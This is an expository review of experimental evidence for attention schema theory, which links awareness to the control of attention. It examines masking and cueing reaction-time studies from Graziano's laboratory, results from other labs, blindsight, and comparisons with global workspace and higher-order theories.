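# Experimental evidence for attention schema theory: awareness, attention control and the temporoparietal junction

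## What the theory claims and what it predicts

Attention schema theory is a theory of consciousness that Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, first proposed in 2011. Attention is the brain's processing of some signals at the expense of others. According to the theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema, and uses it to help steer attention. The theory holds that when people say they are aware of something, they are drawing on what the model contains.

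Graziano's account of consciousness grew out of his ideas about how the brain controls attention, which is why the theory lends itself to experiments. If awareness of an object is the brain's model of its attention to that object, then people who attend to something without being aware of it should control that attention badly. Psychologists can test this by timing people's key presses in response to what appears on a screen.

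### Attention and awareness

*The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) defines attention as the process in which signals in the brain compete and the winning sight, sound or thought grows stronger and has more influence on memory, decisions and movement. Attention is exogenous when something like a sudden flash draws it automatically, and endogenous when it is directed from within, as when someone scans a shelf for a particular book. Graziano's laboratory uses "endogenous" broadly, to include both deliberate direction and direction that people learn and carry out without realising it. A person can also attend to one point while looking at another.

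Awareness is a person's reportable experience of a stimulus, usually measured by asking whether the person saw anything. Graziano and Webb's theory concerns this experience, which they distinguish from the ability to answer correctly about a stimulus. People can have that ability even when they insist they are guessing.

Attention and awareness usually occur together. For example, most viewers who follow a basketball from player to player in a video fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking across the court. But attention can also occur without awareness. Patients with blindsight, a result of brain damage, deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, yet they can often guess correctly what is there. In experiments on one such patient, directing attention to a spot in the blind region improved performance at that spot, though the patient reported no experience of the stimulus.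 Experimenters get a similar result in healthy people by masking, which means showing a second stimulus just after the first so that people do not report the first. The unreported stimulus can still draw attention to its location. Researchers dispute whether awareness ever occurs without attention. Graziano and Webb think their theory makes this unlikely but do not rule it out.

### The theory step by step

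Attention schema theory starts from the claim that the brain builds a model of its own attention, called the attention schema. When someone looks at an apple, the visual system supplies information about the apple, and the schema holds information about the attention on the apple: how intense it is, how widely it is spread, whether a distraction is reducing it, and how it will probably change next.

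According to the theory, the brain then uses the model to control endogenous attention. Engineers have long known that a controller works better with a model of the thing it controls. Exogenous attention doesn't need such a model because an external stimulus can draw it without the person's control.

A similar model can serve for other people. John is likely to react to and remember whatever John attends to, so a model of John's attention helps to predict what John will do. (This link to social thinking is one reason Graziano's laboratory later looked at the temporoparietal junction, a brain region that also takes part in thinking about other minds.)

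The last step of the theory is to explain why people claim to be conscious. A model of attention can be useful for control without including neurons, synapses or electrical signals. Such a model describes attention as something with no physical substance that takes hold of objects and makes them vivid. People have partial access to this description in thought and speech, so they sincerely report a non-physical inner experience. Graziano (2020), in *Consciousness and the attention schema*, prefers "caricature" to "illusion" because a caricature depicts something real, in this case attention.

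Attention schema theory treats attention without awareness as an error in the brain's model of its own attention. In *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness*, Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues (2020) propose that a person is conscious of an object when they are processing it, at least some of their attention is on it, and the schema represents that attention. If only the representation is missing, the person still attends to the object but does not report seeing it.

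Graziano thinks the core of the theory follows from logic, without experiments. In *A conceptual framework for consciousness*, Graziano (2022) reasons from two principles. The first is that nobody can believe or claim anything unless the brain contains information to that effect, so people's belief that they have experience must rest on such information. The second is that the brain's models are never fully accurate, so scientists need not find anything with exactly the properties people ascribe to their experience. Together these principles suggest that the brain contains some physical process, "process A", and a simplified model of it, and that people's claims about an intangible experience come from the model. Graziano calls this the "2+2 approach" and considers its conclusion inescapable.

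Neither principle mentions attention, though. Graziano leaves it to science to discover what process A is, which brain systems carry it out and model it, what the model is useful for, and which species have one. The case for attention rests instead on similarity. Awareness rises and falls with attention, and it resembles attention without its mechanistic details. The inference is reasonable but could be wrong. Several commentators have objected that the theory explains why people say they are conscious but not why they are conscious. Graziano answers that even a real inner experience could not produce the belief in it without information in the brain. This seems right, but an opponent can accept both principles and hold that the information describes experience itself. Reaction times will not settle that dispute, but they can provide evidence on whether awareness is related to attention as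 a control model should be.

### From the arm to attention

Simulations have tested the engineering premise. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained a small neural network to catch a falling ball with a paddle on a 10-by-10-pixel grid. Random noise filled the grid except inside a movable 3-by-3-pixel window, the network's "attention", which had to stay on the ball. A second grid displayed the window's position and served as the schema. After 150,000 training games, the network scored about 3.5 of a possible 5 points for tracking the ball. Without the schema, the same training brought it to only about 0.4, even though the clear patch in the noise already revealed roughly where the window was. Wilterson and Graziano acknowledge that a larger network or longer training might have managed without the schema. Later work narrows the claim.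 Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, gave their agent a marker that it could move independently of the window, and with training the marker became a rough schema. Randomising the marker's moves cut the tracking score from 3.74 to 0.93 out of 4. However, an exact copy of the window's position worked no better than the rough version, and the marker helped most at intermediate levels of noise. At the highest level, the window stood out plainly and the schema hardly mattered. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the gains were specific to judging or predicting the attention of other agents. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) applies the idea to transformers, the networks behind current language models, but does not test it as a theory of the brain.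 The safest reading is that a model of attention helps when a system cannot easily work out from its input where its attention is, though the simulations cannot show how often human brains are in that position.

Graziano's laboratory bases its predictions about people on an analogy with the body schema, the brain's running model of the body's shape, position and movement. This model can drift, so someone who leaves their left hand under a table for a few minutes will have trouble pointing to it from above with their right. In *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016) predict that attention without a good internal model will show the same faults as an arm without one.

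Such an arm wobbles because its controller cannot detect small departures from the desired position. Attention to a useful stimulus should likewise fluctuate over the next half-second or so when the person is unaware of the stimulus.

The arm also gets stuck in useless postures because the controller does not detect that it should move the arm. Attention normally withdraws from a place that has proved irrelevant, and as a result people respond more slowly there for a while. Psychologists call this slowing inhibition of return. The theory predicts that it will shrink or disappear without awareness.

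Finally, outside forces push the arm around more easily. For attention, the outside force is the stimulus, for instance its contrast with the background. A high-contrast spot attracts more attention than a faint one with or without awareness, but a given increase in contrast should make a bigger difference to attention when awareness is absent.

The comparison can be used to predict the direction of each effect, but little about its size. Graziano and Webb point out that an arm controlled with a poor model may go slack or overshoot. By the same reasoning, attention without awareness can be too weak when a task requires holding it and too strong when a task requires dropping it. A finding that attention is stronger or weaker without awareness is therefore not, by itself, evidence for the theory. The experimenter has to decide beforehand what good control would look like in the task.

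### What would count against the theory

Wilterson, Nastase and colleagues (2021) write in *Attention, awareness, and the right temporoparietal junction* that the theory would be falsified if a person had normal endogenous control of attention to an item while unaware of it. Attention without awareness is not enough to falsify the theory, because the theory allows for it. A masked flash that grabs attention would not falsify it either, because that effect is exogenous.

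The theory ties control of attention to an item to awareness of that item in particular. Suppose a cue flashes up and the target usually follows slightly to its right. To use this pattern, the brain needs a description of where attention is now (on the cue) and a rule for where it should go next (to the right). In their 2020 paper, Wilterson and colleagues argue that people who are unaware of the cue lack this description, so they have no starting point for the shift. Being unaware of the rule should do no harm, because the task does not require people to move their attention onto or off the rule. The theory therefore predicts that people who see the cue will shift attention successfully even if they never notice the pattern, and that people who do not see the cue will fail to do so.

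The condition leaves some room for argument because "normal" control needs a standard of comparison, and the condition doesn't cover control that is weakened but still present. A critic would also have to show that participants were unaware of the item and that the task required them to control their attention to that item rather than to something else.

Even a perfect record of confirmed predictions would support only part of the theory. These experiments can show that awareness of a stimulus goes with better control of attention to it, but not that people call themselves conscious because of the model used for that control. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (Thorat and Chopra, 2026) describes the theory as using a proposed mechanism to connect the observed link between awareness and control with the reports people make about experience. The observed link alone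 does not establish that awareness and control share a mechanism, let alone that the mechanism constitutes consciousness. Graziano's laboratory also acknowledges the limits of its evidence. Webb and colleagues write that confirmed predictions would not prove the theory, and Wilterson and colleagues present their 2021 brain scans as a test of "one corner of the theory".

### Measuring attention in milliseconds

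Researchers cannot observe attention directly in these experiments, so they infer it from how quickly participants respond. In a cueing task, a participant looks at the centre of a screen while a brief cue appears to one side, and then a target appears on the same side or the other. The participant presses a key as fast as possible to report a feature of the target, such as which way a line tilts. If the cue has drawn attention to its location, the participant will respond faster to a target there.

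If, for example, a participant takes an average of 500 milliseconds to respond when the target appears where the cue was and 530 milliseconds when it appears on the opposite side, the 30-millisecond difference measures the attention drawn to the cue. A difference of zero would give no sign that the cue had drawn attention, and a negative difference would indicate inhibition of return. To measure endogenous attention, experimenters make the cue informative. If targets usually appear just to the right of the cue, and the participant takes 510 milliseconds to respond to those and 525 to targets just to the left, the 15-millisecond advantage suggests that attention had already moved towards the more likely location.

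Masking lets experimenters compare seen and unseen cues. Webb and colleagues flashed a white spot for about 50 milliseconds and then showed a ring at each of the two possible locations. When the rings appeared immediately after the spot, participants usually reported no spot. When the rings appeared after a gap of about 50 milliseconds, participants usually reported it. The spot was the same in both conditions, so the experimenters could compare the attention scores between them.

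The weakness of masking experiments is that a mask may degrade the brain's information about the cue as well as remove awareness of it, and poorer information could impair control of attention even if the attention schema were intact. If a weak signal were the only cause, we would expect unseen cues to draw less attention than seen ones. The more informative results are therefore those in which an unseen cue draws at least as much attention as a seen one, yet people control that attention less well. Thorat and Chopra note that even these results have another possible explanation. A stronger signal might both bring the stimulus to awareness and trigger a separate control process that limits attention to it.

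## Reaction-time experiments from Graziano's laboratory

Graziano's laboratory published two sets of reaction-time experiments, in 2016 and 2020, and repeated the main comparison of the second set in a brain scanner in 2021. The 2016 experiments tested whether attention shows the same kinds of faults as a poorly controlled arm. The later ones tested whether people can learn to shift attention to one side of a cue they do not see.

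### Steadiness, withdrawal and contrast

In the first experiment, Webb and colleagues measured attention to a white spot at five delays, from about 165 to 590 milliseconds after the spot appeared. The spot didn't indicate where the target would be, but participants had a reason to keep some attention on the spot because the experimenters asked after every trial whether they had seen it. The theory predicted that this attention would be steady only when participants saw the spot.

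Attention did not vary significantly across the five delays when the mask came late enough for people to see the spot (p = .61), but it did when the mask hid the spot (p < .001), and at 270 milliseconds it was higher than for seen spots. The two time courses differed in shape (p = .02). Averaged over all delays, seen and unseen spots drew similar attention. In a later reply to critics, *The temporoparietal junction and awareness*, Graziano (2018) concedes that nobody can make attention identical with and without awareness, but he points to this similar average as evidence that the difference lay in the fluctuations.

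"Steady" needs some qualification. Testing one person at every delay would have taken about seven and a half hours, so Webb and colleagues divided their 75 participants into five groups of 15 and tested each group at one delay. The time course therefore compares different groups and does not track any one person's attention. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Visual Awareness Fine-tunes Brain's Dynamic Attentional Sampling Process* (2025) reports that Yang Fang, Jiang Yi and colleagues found that attention rises and falls rhythmically after both visible and invisible cues, about eight times a second when people see the cue and four times when they do not. A cycle at the faster rate lasts only 125 milliseconds, and Webb's five delays, more than 100 milliseconds apart, were too widely spaced to trace it. Awareness may therefore speed up the fluctuations rather than remove them. That would still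 be an effect of awareness on attention, but not quite the one that the comparison with a wobbling arm suggests.

The mask did not always work. Participants reported the spot on 30% of the trials meant to hide it, compared with 80% of the trials meant to let them see it and 11% of the trials that had no spot. Webb and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only trials on which the participant's answer matched the intended condition. The pattern was nearly the same, and the time courses again differed (p = .03), so the mismatched trials did not produce the result.

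For the second experiment, Webb and colleagues recruited 75 new participants and dropped the question about the spot. The spot was now useless, so a well-controlled system should withdraw attention from it. At 485 milliseconds, participants who could see the spot responded more slowly at its location than on the opposite side, an effect called inhibition of return. When the mask hid the spot, the early advantage at its location faded to zero but never reversed. The two conditions differed significantly at 485 milliseconds (p = .03), and their time courses also differed in shape (p = .02).

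The inhibition appeared at only one of the five delays, in a group of 15 people, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a weaker inhibition without awareness. They also had to infer from the first experiment which spots people saw. Some participants may have missed even the "visible" spots once they had no reason to look for them, but this would have reduced the difference between the conditions rather than created it.

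The two experiments are more persuasive together than separately. People held their attention on a seen spot when asked about it and withdrew their attention when not asked. With unseen spots, being asked made no significant difference at any delay. A test across both experiments confirmed that the effect of being asked on the time course of attention depended on awareness (p = .01). Attention to seen spots rose or fell with the needs of the task. If seen spots simply sent a stronger signal, and a stronger signal always drew more attention, they should have drawn more attention than unseen spots in both experiments.

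The difference in mask timing remains a weakness, because an immediate mask might leave the brain enough information about the spot to draw attention to it but not enough to guide that attention afterwards.

The third experiment used no masks. Webb and colleagues showed 26 people a dark one-pixel dot at one of two contrasts, both close to the limit of what that person could see. Fifty milliseconds later, two characters appeared, and participants had to identify which was a proper letter. They then rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that they had seen a dot. The analysis included only trials rated 1 or 7, which made up 81% of the total. Higher contrast drew more attention overall, but the increase was larger when people were sure they had seen nothing (p = .03 for the difference).

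This matches the prediction about outside forces, but the experimenters did not control which dots people saw. Participants may have noticed faint dots mainly when they were alert or already attending to the correct side. A dot's effect on attention might also level off once its signal is strong enough to be noticed. In that case we would expect seen dots to draw more attention overall. Webb and colleagues found no significant difference of that kind, though 26 people is a small sample for ruling one out.

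### Could people simply decide where to attend?

One objection is that people who see a spot can choose to attend to it, while people who do not see it have nothing to choose. Awareness would then improve control in a trivial way, without an attention schema. Webb and colleagues call this the "cognitive control hypothesis". They consider it partly circular, because it assumes that consciousness of a stimulus brings conscious control without explaining how. They also argue that it fits only the first experiment, because inhibition of return is normally automatic and 50 milliseconds is too short for a decision.

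The argument from inhibition of return is good because few people know they show this effect, and the task gave them no reason to choose to produce it. I find the argument from speed less convincing, and it also creates a problem for the theory.

An attention schema had hardly any time to influence the effect of contrast if that effect was complete within 50 milliseconds. But identifying the letter takes several hundred milliseconds, and if the effect kept developing during that time, slower processes could also have contributed.

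The 2020 experiments answer the objection better, because participants in them shifted their attention according to a rule they did not know.

### Learning to shift attention from a cue

In 2020, Wilterson and colleagues flashed a ring as a cue for 35 milliseconds at one of ten places on a screen, then covered the screen with a grid of black rings. Half a second after the cue appeared, a tilted line came up inside one of the black rings, and participants reported its tilt. For a given participant, the line appeared just to one side of the cue (say, the right) on 70% of trials, just to the other side on 15%, and at the cue's own position on 15%. The exogenous effect was how much faster participants responded when the line appeared at the cue's position, and the endogenous effect was how much faster they responded when it appeared on the likely side than on the unlikely one.

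Experiment 1 provided a baseline. The cue was red, so people could see it despite the black rings, and the experimenters told all 28 participants which side was more likely. The exogenous effect was 7.29 milliseconds and the endogenous effect 8.91. Both effects were small partly because the possible target positions were close together.

In experiment 2, 25 people saw the red cue but were not told about the rule. When questioned afterwards, many had noticed that the target tended to appear near the cue, but none had noticed that it appeared more often on one side. They still responded 10.43 milliseconds faster on the likely side (p = .024). Their exogenous effect was 13.83 milliseconds.

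Experiment 3 used a black cue, which people could not distinguish from the black rings that followed. The 27 participants in the analysis did not know there was a cue. The cue still drew their attention, with an exogenous effect of 7.43 milliseconds (p = .016), but the endogenous effect was 3.78 milliseconds and not significant (p = .199).

The people in experiment 2 saw the cue but did not know what it predicted, and their attention shifted anyway. So the weaker effect in experiment 3, where people were unaware of the cue, cannot be due to not knowing the rule or lacking a conscious strategy. Something else about seeing the cue must have helped in experiment 2. According to the theory, this was the brain's model of the attention on the cue.

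Experiment 4 complicates this account. To find out whether people needed more practice, Wilterson and colleagues gave 36 new participants 600 trials with the hidden cue instead of 200. The first 500 trials produced no clear endogenous effect, but in the last 100, participants responded 10.70 milliseconds faster on the likely side (p = .006), an effect as large as the one in experiment 2, where people could see the cue. Wilterson and colleagues had already excluded the four participants who thought they might have seen the cue.

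A shift of normal size is close to the normal control of attention that would falsify the theory. Wilterson and colleagues suggest that the brain can learn the shift in two ways. The fast way uses the attention schema and requires awareness of the cue, while the slow way builds a habit over hundreds of trials without a schema. They describe the evidence for this as only a hint. The distinction is reasonable, and researchers who study movement draw it too, but it weakens the test. If the brain can shift attention without a schema, a successful shift is no longer evidence that a schema was used. The prediction also changes from a failure to shift attention without awareness to a delay in learning to do so.

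Late learning may not have taken place. Wilterson and colleagues planned in advance to test the last 100 trials, and the result remains significant after correction for testing all six blocks. But they tested the last block against zero, not against the earlier blocks, so they did not directly show an increase. The 2021 study also used 600 trials with a hidden cue and found an average effect close to zero. That average does not rule out late learning, because an effect of 10.70 milliseconds confined to the last 100 trials would raise the average over 600 by less than 2 milliseconds.

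In experiments 5 and 6, Wilterson and colleagues returned to the visible red cue and examined what people had learned. In experiment 5, they tracked the eyes of 30 people to check whether participants had moved their eyes towards the likely side, which would speed up their responses without any shift of attention. The endogenous effect was 9.50 milliseconds over all trials and 9.60 after they removed the 13% of trials with a blink or rapid eye movement. Participants trained to expect targets on the right did not rest their eyes further to the right than those trained to expect them on the left. Among targets at the same screen positions, people still responded 8.36 milliseconds faster if the target lay on the likely side of the cue, so they had learned where to attend relative to the cue and not merely to favour one half of the screen.

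In experiment 6, 44 people practised with cues at 16 positions and then also saw cues at six new positions, where the target was equally likely to appear on either side. During the first 77 trials of this phase, they responded 13.70 milliseconds faster at the new positions when the target was on the side they had learned to expect (p = .017). The effect then faded, as expected, since the learned rule didn't hold at those positions. Wilterson and colleagues compare this transfer to new positions with studies of reaching, in which people who adapt to a force in some directions also adapt in the directions between them. Researchers took the transfer in reaching as strong evidence for an internal model of the arm.

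The transfer shows that people learned more than a separate habit for each position. They may have done so without using a model of attention, since a general association such as "targets appear to the right of cues" would transfer in the same way. Every participant in experiment 6 could see the cue, so the experiment could not test whether the transfer depends on awareness.

### Comparing seen and hidden cues directly

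The argument from experiments 2 and 3 depends on a difference between two groups, but Wilterson and colleagues (2020) tested each group's effect separately against zero. Two effects may not differ significantly from each other even when one differs significantly from zero and the other does not. The effects were 10.43 and 3.78 milliseconds, a gap of 6.65. By this report's calculation from the published figures, the gap has a standard error (the amount an estimate typically varies from sample to sample) of about 5.2. A gap usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, and this one is only about 1.3 times.

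The exogenous effect also fell, from 13.83 milliseconds in experiment 2 to 7.43 in experiment 3. This drop of 6.40 milliseconds is almost the same as the drop in the endogenous effect, and neither drop is significant. These two experiments therefore provide little evidence that hiding the cue harmed endogenous attention in particular, although the hidden cue drew about as much exogenous attention as the red cue in experiment 1.

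In a 2021 scanner study, Wilterson and colleagues made the missing comparison by giving one group a visible red cue and another a hidden black one. Each person completed 600 trials, and the target appeared on the likely side in 85% of them. None of the participants in the analysis had noticed this rule. The endogenous effects from both papers were as follows.

| Experiment | Cue | Participants | Endogenous effect in ms (standard error) | p |
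|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, experiment 1 (rule explained) | Seen | 28 | 8.91 (2.49) | .001 |
| 2020, experiment 2 | Seen | 25 | 10.43 (4.33) | .024 |
| 2020, experiment 3 | Hidden | 27 | 3.78 (2.88) | .199 |
| 2020, experiment 4 (last 100 trials) | Hidden | 36 | 10.70 (3.62) | .006 |
| 2020, experiment 5 | Seen | 30 | 9.50 (2.57) | < .001 |
| 2020, experiment 6 (training) | Seen | 44 | 10.47 (2.00) | < .001 |
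| 2021, visible cue | Seen | 18 | 12.66 (2.70) | < .001 |
| 2021, hidden cue | Hidden | 17 | 0.86 (2.81) | .762 |

The 2021 groups differed by 11.79 milliseconds, with a standard error of 3.89 (p = .0047), which is much better evidence than the 2020 comparison. This report's own calculation combines the 2020 and 2021 gaps, weighting each by its precision (one divided by the square of its standard error). The combined gap is about 9.9 milliseconds, with a standard error of about 3.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The calculation leaves out experiment 4, where the effect in the last 100 trials was no smaller than with a visible cue.

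The effect for seen cues is reliable, since it measured between about 9 and 13 milliseconds in five separate groups. It is less certain how much control people have over attention when the cue is hidden. The 2021 study provides no evidence that hiding the cue spares exogenous attention, because the target never appeared at the cue's position. Wilterson and colleagues rely on their 2020 results for that claim.

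Combining the studies makes the estimate more precise but does not remove a difference between the cues that both studies share, which is that the visible cue was always red and the hidden one black. A red ring stands out from the black rings that follow it, so the brain may keep a clearer record of where it was, whether or not awareness plays a part. The exogenous effect in experiment 3 shows that some information about the black cue's position lasted for half a second, but not that it was as good as the information about the red cue's position.

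In 2021, the two groups also received different instructions. The experimenters told one group about the red cue beforehand but did not mention the black cue to the other. This was sensible because people who know about a hidden cue may look for it and begin to see it. But pointing out a cue can also make it seem important, and people may learn more readily from something they think matters.

The two masking experiments of 2016 do not have these problems, because Webb and colleagues changed only the timing of the mask and kept the white spot and the instructions the same whether or not people were meant to see the spot. But a later mask could still leave a clearer signal from the spot, just as a red cue could leave a clearer signal than a black one, so the agreement between the two designs does not rule out signal quality as the cause.

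## Other laboratories' results and rival explanations

Researchers outside Princeton have studied attention to unseen stimuli with different cues, masks and tasks. Most of them were not testing attention schema theory, which makes their results a useful check on Princeton's. Wilterson and colleagues count four of these studies as evidence for the theory, but other studies have found that unseen cues can guide attention.

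### Studies that fit the theory

In 1997 P. A. McCormick flashed a bar on one side of a screen and put the target on the opposite side in 85% of trials. When participants saw the bar, they responded faster to targets on the opposite side. When a mask hid the bar, they responded faster to targets on the bar's side, so the bar had drawn their attention and they had not redirected it. But as Prasad and Mishra note in *The Nature of Unconscious Attention to Subliminal Cues* (2019), McCormick's participants knew the target would usually appear opposite the bar. The result may show only that people cannot deliberately apply a rule to a bar they have not seen. The Princeton experiments of 2020 were a better test because participants did not know the rule.

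In 2006, Tsushima, Sasaki and Watanabe found that irrelevant motion on a screen disrupted people's performance on another task more when it was too weak to notice than when it was easy to see. Wilterson and colleagues suggest that the brain cannot stop a distractor from drawing attention if its model of attention does not register that this is happening. Alternatively, the brain may have a separate mechanism for suppressing distractors that only a fairly strong signal triggers.

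Lin and Murray (2015), in *More Power to the Unconscious*, kept a cue in the same place for whole blocks of trials and then removed it. While the cue was present, people responded faster to a stimulus at its location if the cue was invisible, but not if it was visible. Wilterson and colleagues take this as evidence that people need awareness to adapt their attention to new conditions. Theeuwes, Mulckhuyse and colleagues (2015), in *Awareness of distractors is necessary to generate a strategy to avoid responding*, suggest more simply that people who can see a distractor adopt a strategy of not responding to it, which would also explain the result.

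*Learning Rapidly about the Relevance of Visual Cues Requires Conscious Awareness* (Travers, Frith and Shea, 2017) is the study closest to the 2020 experiments. Travers and colleagues showed people double arrows that pointed to the target's side on 75% of trials in one block and 25% in another. Both visible and masked arrows affected how fast people pressed the keys, but people adjusted to the reversal only when they could see the arrows. In a second experiment, which measured eye movements, the arrows were right 50%, 69% or 88% of the time, and again people adapted only to arrows they saw. The researchers conclude that learning about a cue within a few trials requires awareness of it.

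That agrees with the Princeton finding that people learn slowly, if at all, from a hidden cue. But Travers and colleagues did not try to separate shifts of attention from direct effects on the hands. A masked arrow pointing left may simply prepare a left-hand response, so the study is better evidence about fast learning than about attention.

Liu and Pitts (2022) refer to the theory by name in one outside experiment, presented in the conference poster *Spatial attention control mechanism modulated by subliminal stimuli*. They recorded the brain waves of 25 people. A visible shape showed participants which side to attend to, and another shape flashed just before it, indicating the same side or the opposite one. A brain signal associated with starting a shift of attention depended both on whether the two shapes indicated the same side and on whether people saw the first. Liu and Pitts suggest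 that an unseen shape disrupts control because the brain fails to inhibit its influence, as the theory would predict. A later signal, associated with preparing for the target, did not differ between conditions. The comparison is complicated by timing, because seen shapes came 144 milliseconds before the visible cue and unseen ones 32 to 108 milliseconds before it, which gave the brain longer to suppress the seen ones.

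### Unseen cues that guide attention

Blindsight provides the most direct challenge to the theory. In *Spatial attention speeds discrimination without awareness in blindsight*, Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz found that attention helped one patient judge stimuli he was not aware of. The theory can explain this result because he could direct attention to a place before anything appeared there. Their earlier experiments, from 1999, are harder for it to explain. Cues inside the patient's blind field directed his attention to a second location, away from the cue, whether or not they gave him any non-visual feeling that something had happened.

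According to the theory, this kind of shift requires awareness of the cue, but the patient did not always manage it. In one experiment, targets appeared away from the cue on 68.75% of trials, yet his attention kept going to the cue's location for hundreds of trials. Results from a single patient also cannot show what undamaged brains do, since his brain may have adapted to the injury. Defenders of the theory still have to explain how the indirect cues worked at all.

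Experiments on inhibition of return, the slowing of responses at a recently cued location, raise a different problem. The 2016 Princeton study found this slowing only for cues that people could see, and took its absence for unseen cues as a sign of poor control. Prasad and Mishra describe two experiments that found it with unseen cues. Mulckhuyse, Talsma and Theeuwes flashed a grey circle for 16 milliseconds as the unseen cue. People responded faster to a target at that location if it appeared at once, but more slowly if it appeared a second later. Ivanoff and Klein also found slowing after about a second, but only when they did not ask participants to report the cue. When they did ask, the cue drew attention at a short delay instead.

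Attention to the unseen cue therefore changed with the task. The Princeton laboratory found such a change only for seen spots. The 2016 study did not test delays as long as a second, so inhibition without awareness may develop later. Slower withdrawal of attention would still be a difference in control. But the theory's prediction that inhibition shrinks or disappears without awareness would then hold only at some delays, and no one derived those delays from the theory.

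In healthy people, unseen symbols can also direct attention. *A Cue from the Unconscious* (Reuss, Kiesel and colleagues, 2012) tested this with the letters V and H at the centre of the screen, one meaning left and the other right. The letter indicated the correct side for 80% of targets. It was visible on half the trials, and on the other half it appeared for 30 milliseconds between two masks. In the first experiment, 26 people responded 25 milliseconds faster after a correct visible letter than after an incorrect one, and 5 milliseconds faster when the letter was masked (p = .042). In the second, 21 people searched for a snowman in a blue or grey hat among 11 others. The advantage was 276 milliseconds with visible letters and 24 milliseconds with masked ones (p = .04).

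The masked letters helped only when the letter on the previous trial had also been masked. After a visible letter, attention still favoured the side that letter had indicated. Reuss and colleagues suggest a similar cause for McCormick's result, in which the hidden bar's pull on attention may have overwhelmed a weak shift to the opposite side. The same could have happened with the hidden rings in the 2020 experiments, although a ring's pull should not have favoured either of the two positions beside it.

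These results count against the claim that endogenous attention always needs a visible cue, but not clearly against the theory. Masked letters had at most a fifth of the effect of visible ones, so control was impaired. The participants also knew what the letters meant and practised with visible letters throughout. The letters appeared at the centre, where participants were already looking, so in the theory's terms the attention schema could represent where the shift started even if it left out the letter.

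Similar limits apply to related work. In *Follow the sign! Top-down contingent attentional capture of masked arrow cues*, Reuss, Pohl and colleagues (2011) found that masked arrows shifted attention when they were right 80% of the time but not when they were right 50% of the time. But people may have learned how reliable the arrows were from visible arrows in the same experiments. In *Masked stimuli modulate endogenous shifts of spatial attention*, Palmer and Mattler put a masked symbol before a visible cue and found that it influenced responses equally in people who were good and bad at recognising it. The masked symbol may, however, work by making the visible cue easier to process. Palmer (2013) concludes in his dissertation, *Spatial Cue-Priming*, that this explains much of the effect on early stages of attention, and that masked symbols directed attention by themselves only when their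 shape matched a side.

Except in blindsight, unseen stimuli mostly trigger shifts of attention that people already know how to make. It is much harder to show that people can learn new shifts from them.

### Were the participants really unaware?

Interpreting these experiments depends on knowing what each participant was unaware of. In the 2020 and 2021 experiments, participants answered questions about the hidden cue only after the session. Wilterson and colleagues explain that asking on every trial would have revealed the cue. They rejected forced-choice tests, in which people must guess even if they saw nothing, partly for the same reason. They also doubt that such tests measure experience.

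Ivanoff and Klein's results justify the concern about asking on every trial, but a forced-choice test can still be given at the end, when it can no longer affect the main task. Reuss and colleagues gave one in a separate session. Participants identified about 59% of the masked letters in the first experiment and 54% in the second, both significantly better than guessing. Those who identified more letters did not show significantly larger effects of the masked letters on attention, though a relationship would be easy to miss in such small groups.

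Recent online experiments with 25,000 people suggest that people who show inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected while attending to something else, may see more than they report. In one experiment, people judged the arms of a cross while an unexpected red line appeared to one side. Of those who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 63.6% then chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a larger follow-up, even people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance. Trials with no extra object showed that people tended to answer "no" when in doubt.

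Some of the Princeton participants who denied seeing the cue may also have experienced it faintly. To guard against this, Wilterson and colleagues showed people a slowed-down trial afterwards and excluded anyone who thought they might have seen the cue, which removed four of the 35 people tested in experiment 3. Correct guesses would not prove awareness, because patients with blindsight also make them.

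Undetected awareness would not explain the main Princeton result. If some people in the hidden-cue groups had glimpsed the cue, they should have shifted their attention more successfully, making the difference between the groups smaller. Undetected awareness could, however, explain the late shift in experiment 4, the effects of masked letters, and perhaps the attention that hidden cues attract. This makes the theory hard to refute, because supporters can attribute any successful shift with a hidden cue to a trace of awareness unless they agree beforehand on a test that would rule out awareness.

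### Is a hidden cue just a weaker signal?

One objection is that masking weakens the signal. Graziano's laboratory can reply that hidden cues still drew exogenous attention, but shifting attention according to a rule may require a stronger signal than attracting it does.

In some experiments, unseen cues have a smaller effect than seen ones, as weaker cues would. Giattino, Alam and Woldorff (2017) measured a cueing effect of 61 milliseconds when people were aware of the cue and 20 milliseconds when they were not.

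Two other findings are harder to explain this way, because neither should have occurred if a weaker signal always meant less attention. In the 2006 experiment, unseen motion caused more disturbance than visible motion, and Lin and Murray's invisible cue had an effect that their visible cue did not. It is still possible, as Thorat and Chopra suggested, that a stronger signal brings about both awareness and a separate control process.

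An experiment could test this by varying the strength of a cue, from levels where people never report seeing it to levels where they do. If control of attention improved steadily as the cue became stronger, signal strength would be the better explanation. A sudden improvement when people began to report the cue would favour awareness as the explanation, though it would not show which theory of awareness is right.

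### Global workspace and higher-order theories

According to global workspace theory, a stimulus becomes conscious when its signal grows strong enough to be available to systems across the brain, including those for speech, memory and decisions. Wilterson and colleagues argue that the simplest form of this theory does not fit the data, because unseen distractors sometimes attract more attention than seen ones. This should never happen if awareness is just the highest level of attention. They do not think this rules the theory out, only that the theory needs an added mechanism.

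The argument works against a theory that equates awareness with the amount of attention at every moment. A defender of global workspace theory can answer that a distractor first attracts enough attention to become conscious, and that other systems then use information about it to turn attention away. By the time the experimenter measures attention, the seen distractor is receiving less. These systems need information about the distractor, but they don't need a model of attention.

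Global workspace theory can also explain the central result of 2020. If the position of a visible cue is available throughout the brain, a learning system can connect it with the position of the target, even if the person never notices the connection. A hidden cue would be available to fewer systems, so learning would be slow or would fail. Attention schema theory deserves some credit for predicting this pattern in more detail, but the pattern does not strongly favour it over global workspace theory, which predicts much the same thing.

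According to higher-order theories, a person is conscious of a stimulus when the brain represents both the stimulus and its own processing of it. In their simplest form, these theories make no specific prediction about how awareness affects attention, so the experiments neither support nor undermine them. Attention schema theory is similar, but it specifies that the extra representation is a model of attention, which the brain uses to control attention.

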